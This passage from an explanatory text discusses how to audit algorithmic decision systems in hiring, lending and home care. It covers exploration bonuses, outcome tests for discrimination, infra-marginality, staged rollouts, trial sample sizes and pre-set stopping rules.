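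The researchers used 88,666 applications to a large American company, whose recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés. They trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017 and compared them on applications from 2018 and early 2019.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
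| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Algorithm with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

Exploring apparently lowered the hiring rate by five percentage points compared with the ordinary algorithm, but the results were still far better than the recruiters'. The exploration bonus may also make up for this loss later by improving predictions.

This was another simulation on past cases, with the same selective labels. If the algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. To estimate the hiring rates, the researchers gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the algorithm's choices but whom recruiters seldom picked. This assumes recruiters had no useful information beyond the recorded facts, and some evidence supports that assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters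 at random, and those let through by strict recruiters did no better at interview than those let through by lenient ones.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers counted an applicant as a success if the company hired them, so if its interviewers undervalued some group, the algorithms would have learned to do the same. The researchers had data on performance ratings and promotions for only a few of the people hired.

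### Bias at the cutoff

Outcomes near a cutoff can also show whether a system applies a stricter standard to one group than another. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares the results of people approved from each group. If a lender's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the lender may be approving only exceptionally reliable Black applicants.

Comparing the averages of everyone approved can mislead, however. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying:

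| Approved applicants | 90% chance of repaying | 50% chance of repaying | Average repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 100 | 70% |
| Group B | 20 | 180 | 54% |

Both groups faced the same cutoff, but the averages make it look as if the lender demanded more from group A, because group A has more applicants far above the cutoff. The comparison that matters is at the cutoff itself, where both groups repay 50% of the time. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) shows the same effect with smooth distributions, where a single 50% cutoff leads to average repayment rates of 71% and 64%. *The problem of infra-marginality in outcome tests for discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem can produce misleading results in practice.

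An auditor can learn borderline people's outcomes from lots drawn near the cutoff or from variation between lenient and strict judges. When neither is available, Gaebler and Goel suggest a combined test, which indicates discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and better outcomes among those approved. They prove that this conclusion is right if one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as the chance of repayment increases. This condition roughly holds when risk is equally easy to judge in both groups. When it isn't, the combined test can fail too. In one example, the lender uses the same cutoff for everyone, yet one group has both a lower approval rate (38% against 50%) and a higher repayment rate (67% against 62%).

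Even a comparison at the cutoff can mislead when scores are noisy. Suppose a score overrates one group by 5 points and underrates another by 5, and the groups are equally good on average. By Arbuzov's formula, if true quality accounts for 60% of the variance in scores, members of the two groups at the cutoff will differ in true quality by 6 points on average (10 × 0.6), which understates the 10-point bias. If the score favours neither group but their average quality differs by 5 points, the gap at the cutoff will still be 2 points (5 × 0.4). A small gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias.

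### Expanding in stages

A system that does well in a small trial can be introduced in a few offices first and in others later. The offices still waiting then show what would have happened without it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test this way. The test rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs as green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Half of the completed jobs lasted 99 days or less. Because this turnover was a serious problem, the main criterion was how long people stayed.

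*Discretion in Hiring* compared workers at locations with and without the test, allowing for differences between locations and dates. An early abstract gives the number of locations as 131 and reports that testing made workers stay about 15% longer.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. If managers made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Instead, their workers left sooner, even when the pools of applicants were similar. In the firms with data on output, their workers were no more productive either. Many of the exceptions were probably mistakes, although some may have been right.

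The managers chose how often to overrule the test, so this part of the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial. A manager might have made exceptions because that month's green applicants were unusually weak. The data also didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test.

An organisation that expands the system in stages can learn more by drawing lots for which offices go first. Otherwise the most enthusiastic or best-run offices may volunteer, and their results may be a poor guide to the rest. Each stage takes time and exposes more people to the system than the last. It would be unethical to start the next stage before seeing the outcomes of the current one, or to keep offices waiting for the sake of the comparison once the benefit is clear.

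### How long a trial takes

Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 decisions a month and gives 1% of them to the system. The system then decides 1,000 cases a month, 20 of which come from a group that makes up 2% of all cases. Detecting an average error of 2 hours in the home-care example took 196 cases, so the trial would need about ten months to find such an error in this group. Detecting an error of 1 hour would take 784 cases, or more than three years.

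Outcomes may also arrive late or not at all. If each takes six months to appear, the trial's result will be known after about 16 months. If only three-quarters of the decisions lead to a visible outcome, the group provides 15 useful cases a month and the trial needs 13 months, plus the delay.

The organisation can save most of this time by sampling the group more heavily. If the system handles 10% of the group's 2,000 monthly cases, it reaches 196 cases in one month. This exposes more of the group's cases to possible errors each month, but far fewer than a full launch would, since the system would then decide about 20,000 of them in ten months.

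The organisation should write down its stopping rules before the trial starts. In home care, it might suspend the system for any group whose awards are shown to be more than 2 hours too low on average, and investigate at once if a client comes to serious harm. The rules need to allow for repeated checking. If the organisation tests the accumulating results ten times at the usual 5% threshold, a system with no average error has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. A threshold of about 1% for each test brings this back to roughly 5%. The organisation can reasonably stop on weaker evidence than that if the possible harm is severe, and demand stronger evidence before expanding. Someone who doesn't answer to the project's managers should be able to stop the trial.

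Whoever measures the outcomes should not know whether a person or the system made the decision. For home care, independent assessors could visit a random sample of clients, including some who were refused help, and judge their needs without seeing how much help each was awarded. Court attendance and length of employment are easier to record, but these data don't exist for people the judge jailed or the firm rejected.

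After a successful trial, the organisation should still give a small random share of cases, perhaps 1%, to several human judges. It can then keep comparing their decisions with the system's if the population or the software changes. Because the judges differ, it will also keep seeing outcomes that a fixed rule would hide. However, some people will get noisier decisions, and the organisation will have to keep its judges in practice. If the human decisions are clearly worse, it is no longer ethical to leave people with them. The organisation can then let the system decide those cases too, send a random sample for independent assessment, and approve a few of the people the system would narrowly refuse.
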